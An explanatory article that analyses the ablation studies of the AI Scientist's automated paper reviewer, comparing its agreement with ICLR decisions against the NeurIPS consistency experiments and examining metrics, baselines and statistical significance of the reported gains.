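# Which components of a language-model paper reviewer improve its agreement with human decisions

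## What is an automated paper reviewer, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An automated paper reviewer is a language model, together with its prompts and the steps around it, that reads a scientific paper and returns a written review, a set of scores and a verdict to accept or reject. A modern model can produce a review from a single prompt, but most designers also have the model revise its own review, show it a past human review as a demonstration, merge several reviews into one, or train the model further on reviews that people wrote. Each addition takes computation or effort. Researchers measure its effect with an ablation, an experiment that adds, removes or swaps one component and holds the rest fixed. They then compare how well the two versions agree with human reviewers' decisions on the same papers.

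Much of the evidence comes from the AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning research ideas, runs the experiments, writes the papers and grades them with its own reviewer. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of that reviewer, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes a version rebuilt on o4-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers), and tests the reviewer's components again.

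### One paper's path through the reviewer

Lu and colleagues print a complete review of "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", an eleven-page paper that their system wrote. The paper is about diffusion models, a class of generative model, and its experiments use small two-dimensional datasets.

The reviewer uses PyMuPDF, a parsing library, to extract the raw text from the paper's PDF, and passes only that text to the model. The model therefore gets the captions and the numbers in the tables but not the plots.

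A program then puts the text into a prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine-learning venue, and supplies the review form and reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. One or more past human reviews can follow as examples, and the paper comes last. The 2024 prompt also instructed the model to be critical and, when unsure, to give bad scores and reject. Yamada and colleagues dropped that instruction from their base prompt and tested it as a variant.

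The model first reasons in free text and then fills in a fixed form that software can read. The form has fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, limitations and ethical concerns, followed by numerical scores and a verdict. The weaknesses listed in the review of the denoising paper included a thin theoretical justification, heavy computational requirements and a narrow choice of datasets. The review gave 3 each for soundness, presentation and contribution, 5 overall on a scale from 1 to 10, and 4 for the reviewer's confidence, with a verdict of "Reject".

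In an optional self-reflection round, which the AI Scientist papers call Reflexion, the model revises its own review. The prompt asks it to check whether the review is accurate and sound and to improve it, but to keep to the spirit of the original unless there are glaring problems. If the model has nothing to change, it repeats the review exactly and adds the words "I am done", which ends the loop early. The 2024 settings allowed up to five rounds.

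The reviewer can also generate several reviews of the same paper, called an ensemble. Both versions of the AI Scientist generate five, using the same model and identical prompts, so the reviews differ only because the model picks its words with some randomness. In 2024 the developers set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to 0.1, a low value that limits how much the reviews can differ. In a final call, the model acts as an area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the reviewers' opinions and recommends a decision. It reads the five reviews and writes a single meta-review in the same format, with its own scores and verdict. For this step, the model is instructed to be cautious and seek consensus.

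One can turn the output into a decision by taking the verdict as written or by applying a decision threshold to the overall score, such as accepting every paper that scores 6 or higher. A 6 is "Weak Accept" on the NeurIPS scale, and Lu and colleagues chose it because it is close to the average score of accepted papers. The denoising paper, which scored 5, is rejected either way. Lu and colleagues put the cost of a review at 25 to 50 US cents.

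### Which parts can be switched off

Text extraction, guidelines and the structured form are the basic parts of the reviewer, and the published ablations do not vary them. Experimenters can change almost everything else, including the base model, the instruction about what to do when unsure, the number of example reviews, the number of self-reflection rounds, the number of reviews in the ensemble and the decision threshold. Yamada and colleagues also tried adding a model that can see the figures. Neither version of the reviewer searches the literature, so any judgement of novelty depends on what the base model learned in training.

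In 2024 the developers used five self-reflection rounds, one example review, five reviews and the meta-review together. The 2026 reviewer keeps the five reviews and the meta-review but drops self-reflection and example reviews. *AI-Scientist*, pradachan's copy of the project's files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the 2024 test runs by their settings. One GPT-4o run has no additions, another has five self-reflection rounds and five reviews, and a third has those plus an example review. The second run differs from the first in two components, so comparing only those two runs cannot separate the components' effects.

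### Why the test papers come from ICLR

Scoring a reviewer against human decisions requires both accepted and rejected papers, but most conferences publish only the accepted ones. NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors opt in. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) releases all its decisions on the public website OpenReview, and Yamada and colleagues call it the only major machine-learning conference that does so. Lu and colleagues tested on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. The 2026 paper uses 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and a further set from 2025.

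Because the decisions are public, they may be in the model's training data, and a reviewer could then score well by recalling them. Splitting the papers by year addresses this problem, since the 2025 papers postdate o4-mini's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

One mismatch is built in from the start. The prompt carries the NeurIPS form and guidelines, while the decisions to be predicted are ICLR's.

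### The measures, worked through on two committees

The usual yardstick for human agreement is an experiment at NeurIPS 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report how they, as program chairs, duplicated 10% of the submissions at random and sent the two copies to separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and none of them knew that a second copy existed. Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews went out, authors later withdrew 118. On the remaining 764 the committees decided as follows:

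| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepts** | 99 | 107 |
| **First committee rejects** | 96 | 462 |

We can grade the second committee as if it were an automated reviewer by treating the first committee's decisions as the truth. Its accuracy is the share of papers on which the two committees made the same decision, (99 + 462) / 764 = 0.73.

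The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it rejects. When the second committee is scored as the reviewer against the first committee's decisions, its false positive rate is 0.17 (96 of 558) and its false negative rate is 0.52 (107 of 206).

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.50 whatever the mix of papers. Here the shares are 99/206 = 0.481 and 462/558 = 0.828, and their mean is 0.654. Both AI Scientist papers report 0.66, probably because of the method that Yamada and colleagues describe. They discard rejected papers at random until both classes are the same size and then take plain accuracy, so the result varies slightly from draw to draw. Their significance tests give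 the human figure once as 0.660 and once as 0.663, from the same committees. The discrepancy is tiny, but some ablations report gains of only a few hundredths.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are right, 99 of 195, or 0.51. Recall is the share of truly accepted papers that the reviewer finds, 99 of 206, or 0.48. F1 is therefore 2 × 99 / (2 × 99 + 96 + 107) = 0.49. This formula does not include the 462 papers that both committees rejected.

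AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores above a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. When computed from scores, it measures ranking without a decision threshold, which helps separate better judgement from a changed willingness to accept. This advantage is lost if the reviewer gives only yes-or-no verdicts, because most pairs of papers then tie and AUC equals balanced accuracy. For the two committees, the accepted paper wins in 39.8% of pairs and ties in 51.3%, so AUC is 0.398 + 0.256 = 0.654, the same as their balanced accuracy.

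The reported human AUC of 0.65 is therefore balanced accuracy. The same seems to be true of the AUCs for the automated reviewers. In Lu and colleagues' table, the AUC of GPT-4o with one example review rises from 0.60 to 0.65 when the decision threshold changes, but an AUC computed from the scores would not depend on the threshold. In the 2026 results, the AUC before the knowledge cutoff, 0.69, equals one minus the average of the two error rates beside it, which is how balanced accuracy is calculated. The AUC columns should not be treated as independent evidence that a component improves ranking.

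### The "always reject" rule

A reviewer that rejects every paper without reading it matches the first NeurIPS committee's decisions on 558 of 764 papers, an accuracy of 0.73. The second committee, which had reviewers and discussion, matches them on 561. If we instead treat the second committee's decisions as correct, rejecting everything matches 569 of them, while the first committee matches 561.

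| Measure | Second committee | "Always reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 (printed as 0.66) | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| AUC, from verdicts | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The first such experiment, which Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, found a similar pattern. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on 43, so they agreed on 123 of 166. A reviewer that rejected every paper would also have agreed with one of the committees on 123.

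Plain accuracy misleads because selective conferences reject most submissions, so a reviewer can raise its score just by leaning towards rejection. How much this helps depends on the share of rejected papers in the test set. Rejecting every paper scores 0.59 on the ICLR 2022 test set, 0.65 on the 2017 to 2024 set and 0.56 on the 2025 set. It would score 0.75 on the full NeurIPS 2025 main track, which accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions. An accuracy of 0.70 is therefore better than rejecting every paper on the first three sets, but worse on the NeurIPS submissions.

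F1 has the opposite weakness, because it can reward a reviewer for accepting everything. Such a reviewer has perfect recall, and its precision equals the acceptance rate. Its F1 is 0.42 on the NeurIPS 2021 papers and 0.61 on a set like the ICLR 2025 one, where 44% of the papers are acceptances. The second score is well above the human committee's 0.49. Balanced accuracy is 0.50 for any reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything, and it is the safest single figure for comparing verdicts across test sets. It still depends on the reviewer's threshold for acceptance, so it should be reported with the two error rates.

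### Measures for scores

Some researchers compare scores instead of verdicts. They measure rating error, usually as the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the automated reviewer's score and the human score. The human score is normally the mean of the scores given by a paper's human reviewers. *CycleResearcher*, for example, reports that its reviewer model, CycleReviewer, had a mean absolute error 26.89% lower than that of individual human reviewers.

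A reviewer can have a low rating error without being able to tell papers apart. If three papers have human averages of 4, 5 and 6, a reviewer that gives every paper a 5 is off by 0.67 on average. One that gives them 6, 7 and 8 is off by 2, even though it ranks them correctly. Comparing an automated reviewer's error with an individual person's also favors the automated reviewer, because one person's score reflects that person's idiosyncrasies, and a guess near the middle of the scale avoids them.

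Spearman correlation compares only how two sets of scores rank the papers. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of papers and d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the example, the second reviewer's correlation is 1, and the first's is undefined because its scores are all the same.

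For the NeurIPS committees, Beygelzimer and colleagues report the related Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. It was 0.586 between the two committees' average final scores. Correlating only the accept-or-reject decisions, using the counts above, gives 0.31 (the Pearson and Spearman formulas give the same result on yes-or-no data). Reducing the scores to decisions loses a good deal of agreement, presumably much of it on papers near the acceptance threshold. The area chairs' notes support this. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of all 882 papers, including withdrawn ones, but the figure falls to 16.0% if we treat them as agreeing whenever an area chair had marked the decision as one that could go the other way.

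Averaging over more people also raises correlations, because individual noise cancels out. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between two randomly chosen human reviewers of the same ICLR paper, and 0.18 between the model's score and the average of all the human reviewers. They concluded that the model agrees more closely with the average reviewer than reviewers do with one another. But they compared the model with an average, which is less noisy than a single reviewer's score. A fair test would have correlated a single human's score with the average of the others.

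### What the human baseline can bear

Both AI Scientist papers compare their reviewer's results on ICLR papers with the human committee figures from NeurIPS 2021. The human and automated results therefore cover different submissions, from different conferences and mostly from different years. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, but argue that it is the only one possible because only ICLR releases its rejections and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment of its kind.

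The change of papers matters most for measures that depend on the acceptance rate, such as F1. If the second NeurIPS committee had kept its error rates of 0.17 and 0.52 but judged a set with the 44% acceptance rate of the ICLR 2025 test papers, its F1 would have been 0.57 instead of 0.49. Part of any F1 lead over the "human" baseline therefore comes from the test set's higher acceptance rate. That rate is also higher than the conference's own, since ICLR 2025 accepted 32% of main-conference submissions according to the same paper. Counting the 118 withdrawn papers as agreed rejections would also raise the baseline's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.77.

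The "human" in that row is also a whole committee. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews, the authors replied to them, and an area chair and a senior area chair settled the outcome. The automated reviewer has only the manuscript. It could still score above 0.66, because the second committee's decisions were noisy too. A reviewer that predicted what most committees would decide could agree with any one of them more often than a second committee does. Whether such decisions are a good target is a separate question, since half of the papers accepted in 2021 would have been different with a different committee.

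## What did the AI Scientist's two sets of ablations find?

The developers of the AI Scientist tested their reviewer's components in 2024 and again for the 2026 paper, and the second round largely reversed the conclusions of the first. Lu and colleagues reported that self-reflection and an example review each added about 2 points of accuracy, and saw no clear gain from combining five reviews. Yamada and colleagues, the same six researchers plus two others, kept the five reviews and dropped the other two components.

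### The 2024 tests with GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 500 papers from ICLR 2022 and compared several configurations of the reviewer. Self-reflection raised accuracy by 2 points, as did adding a single example review from the ICLR 2022 review guidelines. Each gain means ten more decisions that match the conference's, and Lu and colleagues describe both components as helping "substantially". Merging five reviews into a meta-review made no substantial difference to performance, though they note that it can reduce variance. Their final reviewer used all of these components, including the meta-review.

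Lu and colleagues do not state whether they tested each component alone or on top of the others. The run settings in pradachan's copy of the project files suggest the latter, because the only listed GPT-4o run with an example review also has five self-reflection rounds and five reviews. The published accuracies are consistent with this. GPT-4o has an accuracy of 0.70 with one example, the same figure that Lu and colleagues give for the full combination, and 0.68 without an example. If these two versions differ only in the example, then the example added 2 points to a reviewer that already had the other components. It is unclear which other components the reviewer had when self-reflection added its 2 points.

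The main results table compares three models. Some rows use the model's own verdict, and others apply a decision threshold to its overall score.

| 2024 reviewer | Decision rule | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | verdict | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | verdict | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
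| GPT-4o, no example | verdict | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, one example | verdict | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | score of 8 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | score of 6 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, no example | score of 6 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, one example | score of 6 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

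The table omits AUC because the reported AUC equals balanced accuracy in every row. The 95% intervals for balanced accuracy range from ±0.01 to ±0.04.

When the two cheaper models made the accept-or-reject decisions themselves, they did barely better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that humans had rejected, a tendency that Lu and colleagues call a persistent over-optimism bias, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of those they had accepted. Accepting papers by score instead, with a threshold of 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, raised both models to a balanced accuracy of 0.59, still below GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, but it struggled to follow the review template consistently and is not in the table.

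The GPT-4o rows also complicate the claim about the example review, because whether the example helped depends on the measure and the decision rule. Under the model's own verdicts, the example raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.70 but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.60 and F1 from 0.43 to 0.37. The reviewer became stricter, accepting 4% of the papers that humans had rejected, down from 11%, and rejecting 76% of the papers that humans had accepted, up from 67%. With a threshold of 6, the example raised accuracy by 3 points and balanced accuracy by 2.

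The baseline for plain accuracy also needs correcting. Lu and colleagues report 0.59 for a reviewer that rejects every paper, but the error rates in the other rows imply that about 63% of the papers were rejected, which would make the baseline about 0.63. An accuracy of 0.70 would then beat the baseline by about 0.07 instead of 0.11.

Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o with one example and a threshold of 6 for their main comparison with the human committees of NeurIPS 2021. They call its F1 score "superhuman", at 0.57 compared with 0.49 for the committees, and its balanced accuracy human-level, at 0.65 compared with the committees' 0.66. They acknowledge that its false positive rate leaves room for improvement, at 0.31 compared with the committees' 0.17.

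### The 2026 tests with o4-mini

Yamada and colleagues organized their tests more clearly. They compared four base models, chose o4-mini, and then made one change at a time to a base version of the reviewer. Their supplement reports all six measures for each version. In the table below, the o4-mini row is the base version, and each later row adds one thing to it.

| 2026 reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
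|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| **o4-mini (base)** | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| + accept when unsure | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| + reject when unsure | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
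| + vision model for figures | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| + 1 self-reflection round | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| + 2 self-reflection rounds | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| + 1 example review | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| + 2 example reviews | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| + 3 reviews combined | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
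| + 5 reviews combined (final) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The 95% intervals are wide, from ±0.10 to ±0.13 for balanced accuracy and mostly around ±0.09 for the other measures. Yamada and colleagues do not state how many papers they used for these tests, but intervals of that width fit a sample of about 100.

The base model made the largest difference. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.54 with GPT-4o to 0.72 with o4-mini, while the five-review ensemble added 0.05. Yamada and colleagues write that o4-mini performs best on all metrics, but in their table it leads only on balanced accuracy, F1 and AUC. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have higher plain accuracy and lower false positive rates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower false negative rate. These exceptions matter little, since GPT-4o reached its accuracy of 0.68 while rejecting 88% of the accepted papers, and rejecting every paper would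 have scored 0.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the lenient model in 2024, and GPT-4o a strict one. All the rows use the models' own decisions, so a model whose default leniency suits the test set has an advantage that the thresholds used in 2024 would have reduced.

The two prompt variants tell the model to accept or to reject when it is unsure. With the instruction to accept, o4-mini accepted every paper that had been accepted and 88% of those that had been rejected, and its balanced accuracy fell to 0.56. With the instruction to reject, it had the highest accuracy in the table, 0.74. Its false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18 and its false negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41, while balanced accuracy, F1 and AUC barely changed. Yamada and colleagues judged that neither instruction brought a meaningful improvement. That is fair if the aim is to separate good papers from bad ones, but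 someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting weak papers would prefer the stricter prompt. Its error rates are also the closest in the table to the human committees' 0.17 and 0.52.

Adding a vision model so that the reviewer could see the figures changed little. Only the reported F1 moved much, from 0.62 to 0.46, but the 0.46 is probably a mistake, because the error rates in the same row imply an F1 of about 0.64.

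One round of self-reflection changed no measure by more than 2 points. Two rounds raised accuracy, F1 and AUC by 2 or 3 points and lowered the false positive rate by 6, but balanced accuracy fell by 2 points and the false negative rate rose slightly. Example reviews had no consistent effect. Adding one example review improved balanced accuracy, accuracy, F1 and AUC by 1 to 3 points, did not change the false negative rate, and raised the false positive rate by 2 points. Adding two made the reviewer worse than the base version on every measure except the false positive rate.

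Combining three reviews also gave a mixed result, lowering balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.66 but raising AUC from 0.70 to 0.71. Those two measures should move together when a reviewer gives only verdicts, so the opposite changes suggest that the table is noisy. Only the five-review ensemble improved all six measures. It raised balanced accuracy by 5 points and accuracy, F1 and AUC by 4 each, and lowered the false positive rate by 3 points and the false negative rate by 6. Yamada and colleagues therefore adopted it and left out self-reflection and example reviews.

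### How far the results conflict

Lu and colleagues reported their gains in plain accuracy, which Yamada and colleagues also reported. On that measure, the two groups' results differ less than their conclusions do.

| Change in accuracy | 2024, GPT-4o | 2026, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | +0.02 | −0.01 (one round), +0.03 (two rounds) |
| Example reviews | +0.02 (one) | +0.01 (one), −0.01 (two) |
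| Combined reviews | no substantial change (five) | +0.01 (three), +0.04 (five) |

Two rounds of self-reflection improved accuracy more in 2026 than self-reflection did in 2024, when it already helped substantially. A single example helped slightly less than before. The finding on ensembling changed most, from no substantial gain in 2024 to a gain of 4 points in 2026.

Part of the reversal comes from a stricter standard of success, because Yamada and colleagues looked for a component that improved every measure. The example review would have failed that test in 2024 too, since it raised GPT-4o's false negative rate whether Lu and colleagues used the model's verdict or a threshold. A component that makes a reviewer stricter or more lenient rarely meets this standard, because it normally improves one error rate and worsens the other. In 2026 the single example review improved neither error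 rate, leaving the false negative rate unchanged and raising the false positive rate by 2 points.

The experiments also differed in several ways at once. Sakana AI, which employs several of the authors, says that new foundation models and improvements to the system shaped the year and a half of work behind the *Nature* paper. By the second ablations, the team had replaced GPT-4o with a reasoning model and the 500 ICLR 2022 papers with what appears to be a sample from 2017 to 2024. The "always reject" and random baselines in the ablation table are identical to those for the 2017 to 2024 papers in the final validation, which suggests that the two sets of papers came from the same collection.

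The 2026 base prompt also no longer told the model to reject when unsure. Adding that instruction to o4-mini's prompt cut the false positive rate by 27 points. A component that makes a reviewer stricter could easily affect an already strict reviewer differently from one that accepts almost half of the rejected papers.

In the 2024 ablations, the researchers seem to have added the components one on top of another, so the example review had to improve a reviewer that already used self-reflection and combined five reviews. In 2026 they added each component to the base version alone. Neither design shows how the components work together. This matters in practice for the 2026 design because Yamada and colleagues dropped self-reflection and example reviews without reporting a test of either one alongside the five-review ensemble. They also tested no more than two rounds of self-reflection, although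 the 2024 reviewer allowed up to five.

Neither paper reports an experiment that isolates the cause of the reversal. Running GPT-4o on the 2026 papers with one review and with five would show whether the new base model explains the gain from ensembling. Running o4-mini with and without the 2024 instruction, each time with and without an example review, would show whether the prompt explains the change in the example's effect. Without such tests, we cannot conclude from the 2026 results that reasoning models make self-reflection and examples unnecessary, or from the 2024 results that GPT-4o needed them.

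### The final validation and the check for memorized decisions

After choosing the five-review version, Yamada and colleagues tested it on the 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on the 2025 papers, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. They do not state the size of the 2025 set. It was probably also about 1,000, because 44% of its papers were acceptances and 876 papers remained after they discarded enough rejections to equalize the two classes.

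| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Final reviewer, 2017 to 2024 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Final reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The published *Nature* article gives the same figures, and in it Yamada and colleagues describe the reviewer's agreement with human decisions as comparable to the agreement between human committees. To support this, they balanced the classes in both the human and the automated data and compared accuracy. The reviewer scored 0.691 against the committees' 0.660 on the older papers (p = 0.32), and 0.660 against 0.663 on the 2025 papers (p = 0.92). Neither difference is statistically significant, though samples of this size could easily miss a true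 gap of a few points. The reviewer's F1 score was significantly higher in both periods, by 0.128 and 0.172, but Yamada and colleagues caution that the difference between the ICLR and NeurIPS papers could explain this.

The automated reviewer and the human committees had similar balanced accuracy but tended to make opposite kinds of mistakes. The human committees were far more likely to reject an accepted paper than to accept a rejected one. The automated reviewer rejected 17% of the accepted papers from 2025 and accepted 52% of the rejected ones. The supplement wrongly lists the false positive rate among the measures on which the reviewer is comparable to people, since the reviewer's rate is 0.45 or 0.52 and the human rate is 0.17. At ICLR 2025's overall acceptance rate of 32%, a reviewer with the 2025 error rates would accept about 62% of all submissions, and more than half of the papers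 it accepted would be ones the conference had rejected.

Lu and colleagues had no comparable check for memorized decisions because all their test papers came from a conference held two years before GPT-4o's release. In the 2026 validation, balanced accuracy was 3 points lower on the 2025 papers than on the older ones. Yamada and colleagues conclude that contamination may exist but has at most a minimal effect, because the reviewer still matched the human figure on papers it could not have seen.

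The small drop is reassuring, but it does not measure the effect of memorization. The two sets also contain different papers and different shares of acceptances, and a 3-point difference could be due to chance. The false negative rate was 0.17 in both periods, and the whole decline came from the reviewer accepting more of the rejected papers. This hints that o4-mini was not recognizing well-known accepted papers from its training data, since it would then be expected to miss more accepted papers after the cutoff. Recalling rejections could still have helped it on the older papers, since ICLR publishes those too.

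Yamada and colleagues also tested the automated reviewer on three AI-generated papers they had submitted to an ICLR 2025 workshop, where one scored above the acceptance threshold. With its usual prompt, the reviewer rated all three below the standard for a conference. After they adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it rated one above the standard, the same paper that the human reviewers had favored. Picking one of the three at random would have matched the human reviewers a third of the time.

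The five-review version had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in the ablation but only 0.69 in the validation on all 1,000 older papers, even though both tests seem to draw on the same collection. Some decline was likely, because the version that scores highest in a small, noisy comparison usually does so partly by luck. But 0.69 is also lower than the 0.72 that o4-mini scored in the ablation without any added components. Yamada and colleagues do not report how that simpler version performs on the full set of older papers or on the 2025 papers, so their validation does not show how much of the finished reviewer's performance comes from combining five reviews.

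## Which reported gains are larger than chance and more than a change of threshold?

Of the changes that Yamada and colleagues tested for their 2026 reviewer, only switching the base model improved agreement with human decisions by more than chance could explain. The five-review ensemble they adopted matched the human decision on about four more papers out of 100. Telling the reviewer to reject when unsure matched it on nine more, but mainly by making the reviewer stricter on a test set where humans had rejected most of the papers. The 2024 tests used more papers, but the gain from the example review could also be due to chance, and it is the only 2024 gain that readers can check from the published figures.

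### How many papers the 2026 ablation used

The estimate that the ablation by Yamada and colleagues used about 100 papers comes from their margins of error. When a reviewer gets a share p of n papers right, the 95% margin on that share is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The base reviewer's accuracy was 0.65, with a margin of ±0.09 in one row of the table and ±0.10 in another, which imply about 108 and 87 papers respectively.

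This calculation is not enough by itself, because the final validation on 1,000 papers has margins of the same width. Yamada and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 ± 0.10 there, a margin about three times as wide as the ±0.03 that 1,000 papers should give. The balanced accuracy in the same row is 0.69 ± 0.04. It uses only 698 of the papers, so its margin should be slightly wider than the one for plain accuracy, but it is less than half as wide. The 2025 results have the same problem. The team calculated its margins with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws papers from the test set and measures how much the result varies. Perhaps the bootstrap drew only 100 papers at a time for every measure except balanced accuracy.

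The balanced accuracy margins are better evidence. In the ablation they range from ±0.10 to ±0.13, which fits a calculation on about 70 papers, roughly the number left from 100 after discarding enough rejections to equalize the classes.

The error rates are also consistent with a sample of 34 accepted and 66 rejected papers. The base version's false negative rate of 0.15 would be 5 of the 34 accepted papers, and its false positive rate of 0.45 would be 30 of the 66 rejected ones. It would get the other 65 papers right, which matches its accuracy of 0.65. The same class sizes reproduce the accuracy, F1, AUC and both error rates exactly in seven of the table's 13 distinct rows, and to within 0.01 in four more.

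The remaining two rows seem irregular. With one example review, the accuracy, F1 and AUC all imply a false negative rate of 0.09, so the printed 0.15 is probably a copying error. The vision model's figures fit a test set in which only about 19% of the papers were accepted. Yamada and colleagues may have tested that version on different papers, which would explain its low F1 better than a misprint would.

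The gains look small when counted in papers. The five-review ensemble got 69 papers right and the base version got 65, a difference of two accepted papers and two rejected ones. Those two accepted papers account for the ensemble's largest improvement on any measure, the fall in the false negative rate from 0.15 to 0.09. The printed margin of ±0.07 on the base version's false negative rate is also too narrow. It would be right for 100 accepted papers, but with 34 it should be about ±0.12.

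### Comparing two versions on the same papers

The reported margins of error apply to each version separately, so checking whether they overlap is a poor test of a component. All the versions, except perhaps the vision model, seem to have reviewed the same papers. Two versions will often misjudge the same paper, so much of the chance variation from the choice of papers cancels out when they are compared. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, recommends analyzing the difference between two models on each question instead of comparing their averages.

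A paired analysis of controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can. This benefit can be large on small tests, where standard errors are larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers half of 164 questions correctly, whose score has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, the usual paired test is McNemar's test. It uses only the papers on which the two versions disagree, because on each of these exactly one version matches the human decision. If the added component makes no difference, each version should match the human decision on about half of these papers, as with tosses of a fair coin.

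Suppose two versions of a reviewer disagree on 15 of 100 papers, and the new version is right on 10 of them and the old one on 5. The new version's accuracy is 5 points higher, but 15 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven 30% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.30. With the same proportions on 1,000 papers, the split is 100 to 50 and the p-value is below 0.0001.

At this rate of disagreement, an experimenter who tested both versions on the same papers would need about 470 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. Testing the versions on separate sets of papers would take about 1,400 papers for each. Lu and colleagues reported 2-point gains for self-reflection and for the example review. Detecting a gain of that size would take about 2,900 papers, even with both versions tested on the same ones.

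Neither AI Scientist paper reports a paired test of a component, which would compare two versions of the reviewer on the same papers. The significance tests in the 2026 paper only compare the finished reviewer with human committees. Readers cannot run the paired test themselves, because the published tables don't give the number of papers on which two versions disagreed. The tables do limit what the result could have been.

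In the most favorable case, the five-review ensemble changed only four decisions and improved all of them, which gives a p-value of 0.125. It probably changed more, some for the worse, and the p-value would then be higher. In a test of 100 papers, a component must gain at least six papers to reach the conventional 0.05 level, even if it never turns a right decision into a wrong one. None of the versions with self-reflection, example reviews or combined reviews gained more than four.

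A component needs an even larger gain when it is one of several tested. Yamada and colleagues tried nine additions to the base version, so one is fairly likely to look good by chance. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 level by nine, after which a component would have to gain at least nine papers without losing any. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats ablations as a case of this problem. After comparing six models on 1,497 shared questions, he concludes that claims about their ranking hold up only if the analysis pairs the questions and corrects for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not statistically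 significant.

In 2024, adding self-reflection made the reviewer right on ten more papers out of 500. That gain would be statistically significant only if at most 20 papers switched between right and wrong, counting both directions, and Lu and colleagues do not report how many did.

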